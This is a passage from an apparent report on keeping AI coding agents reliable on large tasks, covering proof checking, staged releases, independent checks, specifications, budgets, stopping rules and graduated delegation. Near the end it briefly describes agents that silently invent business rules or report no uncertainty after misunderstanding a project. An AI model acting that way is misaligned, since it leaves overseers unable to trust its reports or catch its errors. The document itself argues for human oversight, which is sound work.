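The proof checker rejects every faulty step, so this task can avoid the fault that the earlier arithmetic would make almost certain in a task with so many parts. Agents can make thousands of mistakes, which slow the work but don't enter the finished proof. The chance that a fault escapes the checker is close to zero at each step, so the total chance stays small even over a very long proof.

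The checker also removes much of the difficulty that *CooperBench* exposed. A long proof consists of smaller results called lemmas, each with an exact statement. One agent can use another's lemma without reading its proof or trusting its author, because the checker confirms that the lemma is true as stated and fits where it is used. It won't accept a proof while a promised lemma is missing.

People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians mean, and that the proof relies on no unauthorised assumption. But the theorem takes one line to state, however long the proof gets. With an ordinary product, the part that people must check usually grows with the code.

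The shop would struggle to write a complete specification of refunds. It would need a rule for every combination of discounts, split deliveries, gift cards and late payments, many of which it would discover only when a customer ran into one. The specification would also have to describe how the payment provider's system, which the shop doesn't control, behaves when it fails, and define what counts as customers understanding the refund page. Tax rules and return policies change, so even a complete specification would need constant maintenance.

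Some software work can be checked in a way that comes closer to a proof. When an agent rewrites an existing program in another language, the old program can supply the expected answers. *SWE-Marathon* includes a task of this kind, a tool for analysing Java code, with 68,186 comparisons against an established version. Such a check can still miss errors on inputs that nobody compared, and it counts the old program's bugs as correct behaviour. A thorough check doesn't help the agent succeed, but it reveals failures that would otherwise stay hidden, so an organisation that has one can more safely give agents larger tasks.

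### Ways to keep larger tasks under control

#### Smaller releases

An organisation can let an agent work on a large task but release the result in small units. If the risk per unit stays at 2%, the expected number of escapes from 50 units is one whether they are released together or separately. But with separate releases, the team can watch each unit in production before adding the next. If customers start getting double refunds, the team has one recent change to examine and reverse instead of 50. The risk per unit may also fall, because reviewers do better with small changes.

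At ten minutes each, 50 approvals take more than eight hours, and waiting a day after each release takes ten working weeks in total. The shop can shorten this time by letting automatic checks handle the harmless units.

Splitting the work doesn't protect against faults that appear only when the parts combine, as with the refund function and the button that calls it. The release that connects such parts therefore needs tests of the whole feature and a named approver, even if its edits are small.

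#### Checks that use different information

In the example with 127 escapes, a fourth layer similar to the others removed only about 15. If the shop instead adds a check that finds half of the 100 invisible defects and none of the rest, escapes fall to about 77. This check would look useless in a comparison of detection rates because it catches only 5% of all defects.

Support staff could work out the right refund for each of 20 past orders before they see the software's results. They know about cases the specification leaves out. The nightly comparison with the payment provider's statement also uses information the agent didn't write. Another review by a language model is cheaper and easier to add, but it will usually start from the same specification, and models tend to make the same mistakes.

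#### Formal specifications and contracts

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes specification-driven development, in which agents derive their plans, code and tests from a written specification and check the results against it. This should prevent many of the mismatches in *CooperBench*, because every agent can look up whether amounts are in pounds or pence. But it also makes a mistake in the specification more harmful, because the mistake passes into both the code and the tests, so the code passes its tests even though both are wrong.

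People's time is therefore better spent on the rules than on most of the code. A person at the shop can read ten rules about when money moves, and an agent can help by listing cases the rules don't cover. The shop can then ask for a machine-checked proof of the most important rule, that total refunds never exceed what the customer paid.

Agents that work in parallel also need contracts with each other. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange exact function signatures, which state a function's name, inputs and output, and run integration checks before they report that their work is compatible. A compiler can enforce part of such a contract. Early planning also seemed to reduce merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent's first message set out a plan and in 51.5% of the others. This is a correlation, and avoiding conflicts did not by itself make the merged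 features work.

#### Budgets and stopping rules

A budget limits how much an agent may spend or how many times it may try before the work goes to a person. Hua includes repair budgets and points for human intervention in the software that coordinates a factory's runs. Bhati proposes, but has not tested, budgets for cost, reliability and people's attention that would together determine how much autonomy a task gets.

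Limiting the number of attempts an agent gets saves money and protects quality. Suppose a gate passes 5% of bad solutions, and an agent that can't solve the task keeps submitting different bad ones. The chance that at least one passes is 14% after three attempts and 64% after twenty.

*SWE-Marathon* offers some evidence on when to stop an agent's run. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens passed 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest. Repetition predicted failure much more clearly than token use did. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as streaks of identical tool calls grew longer. One run in another harness made the same call 877 times in a row. Hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure, so stopping a run won't make it succeed, but it saves money and brings in a person sooner.

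Stopping rules don't help when an agent finishes quickly and within budget but produces the wrong result. For the shop, an agent that invents a rule for partly shipped orders without telling anyone is more dangerous than one that gets stuck.

#### Wider delegation with exceptions for people

The last approach is to let agents handle most work from request to release and call on people only for exceptions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends expanding an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action. A good record in one class doesn't count towards another, so an agent that edits help pages well doesn't gain permission to run migrations. Some actions always need approval, however much authority an agent has gained.

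This is a sensible way to delegate small, frequent changes, because the shop can gather evidence about them. If 300 randomly checked changes contain no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%, by the same 3/*n* rule as for misclassified changes. At ten changes a day, gathering that evidence takes 30 days.

For large tasks, the evidence comes in too slowly. If the shop gives agents four month-long projects a year, 300 of them would take 75 years, and the shop would go through several generations of models before it learned much about the first. The shop also can't rely on agents to flag exceptions, because an agent that misunderstood a project in its first week may report no uncertainty in its fourth. The shop therefore needs to set decision points for a month-long project in advance, such as approval of the refund rules, the database design and the first payment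 to a real customer.
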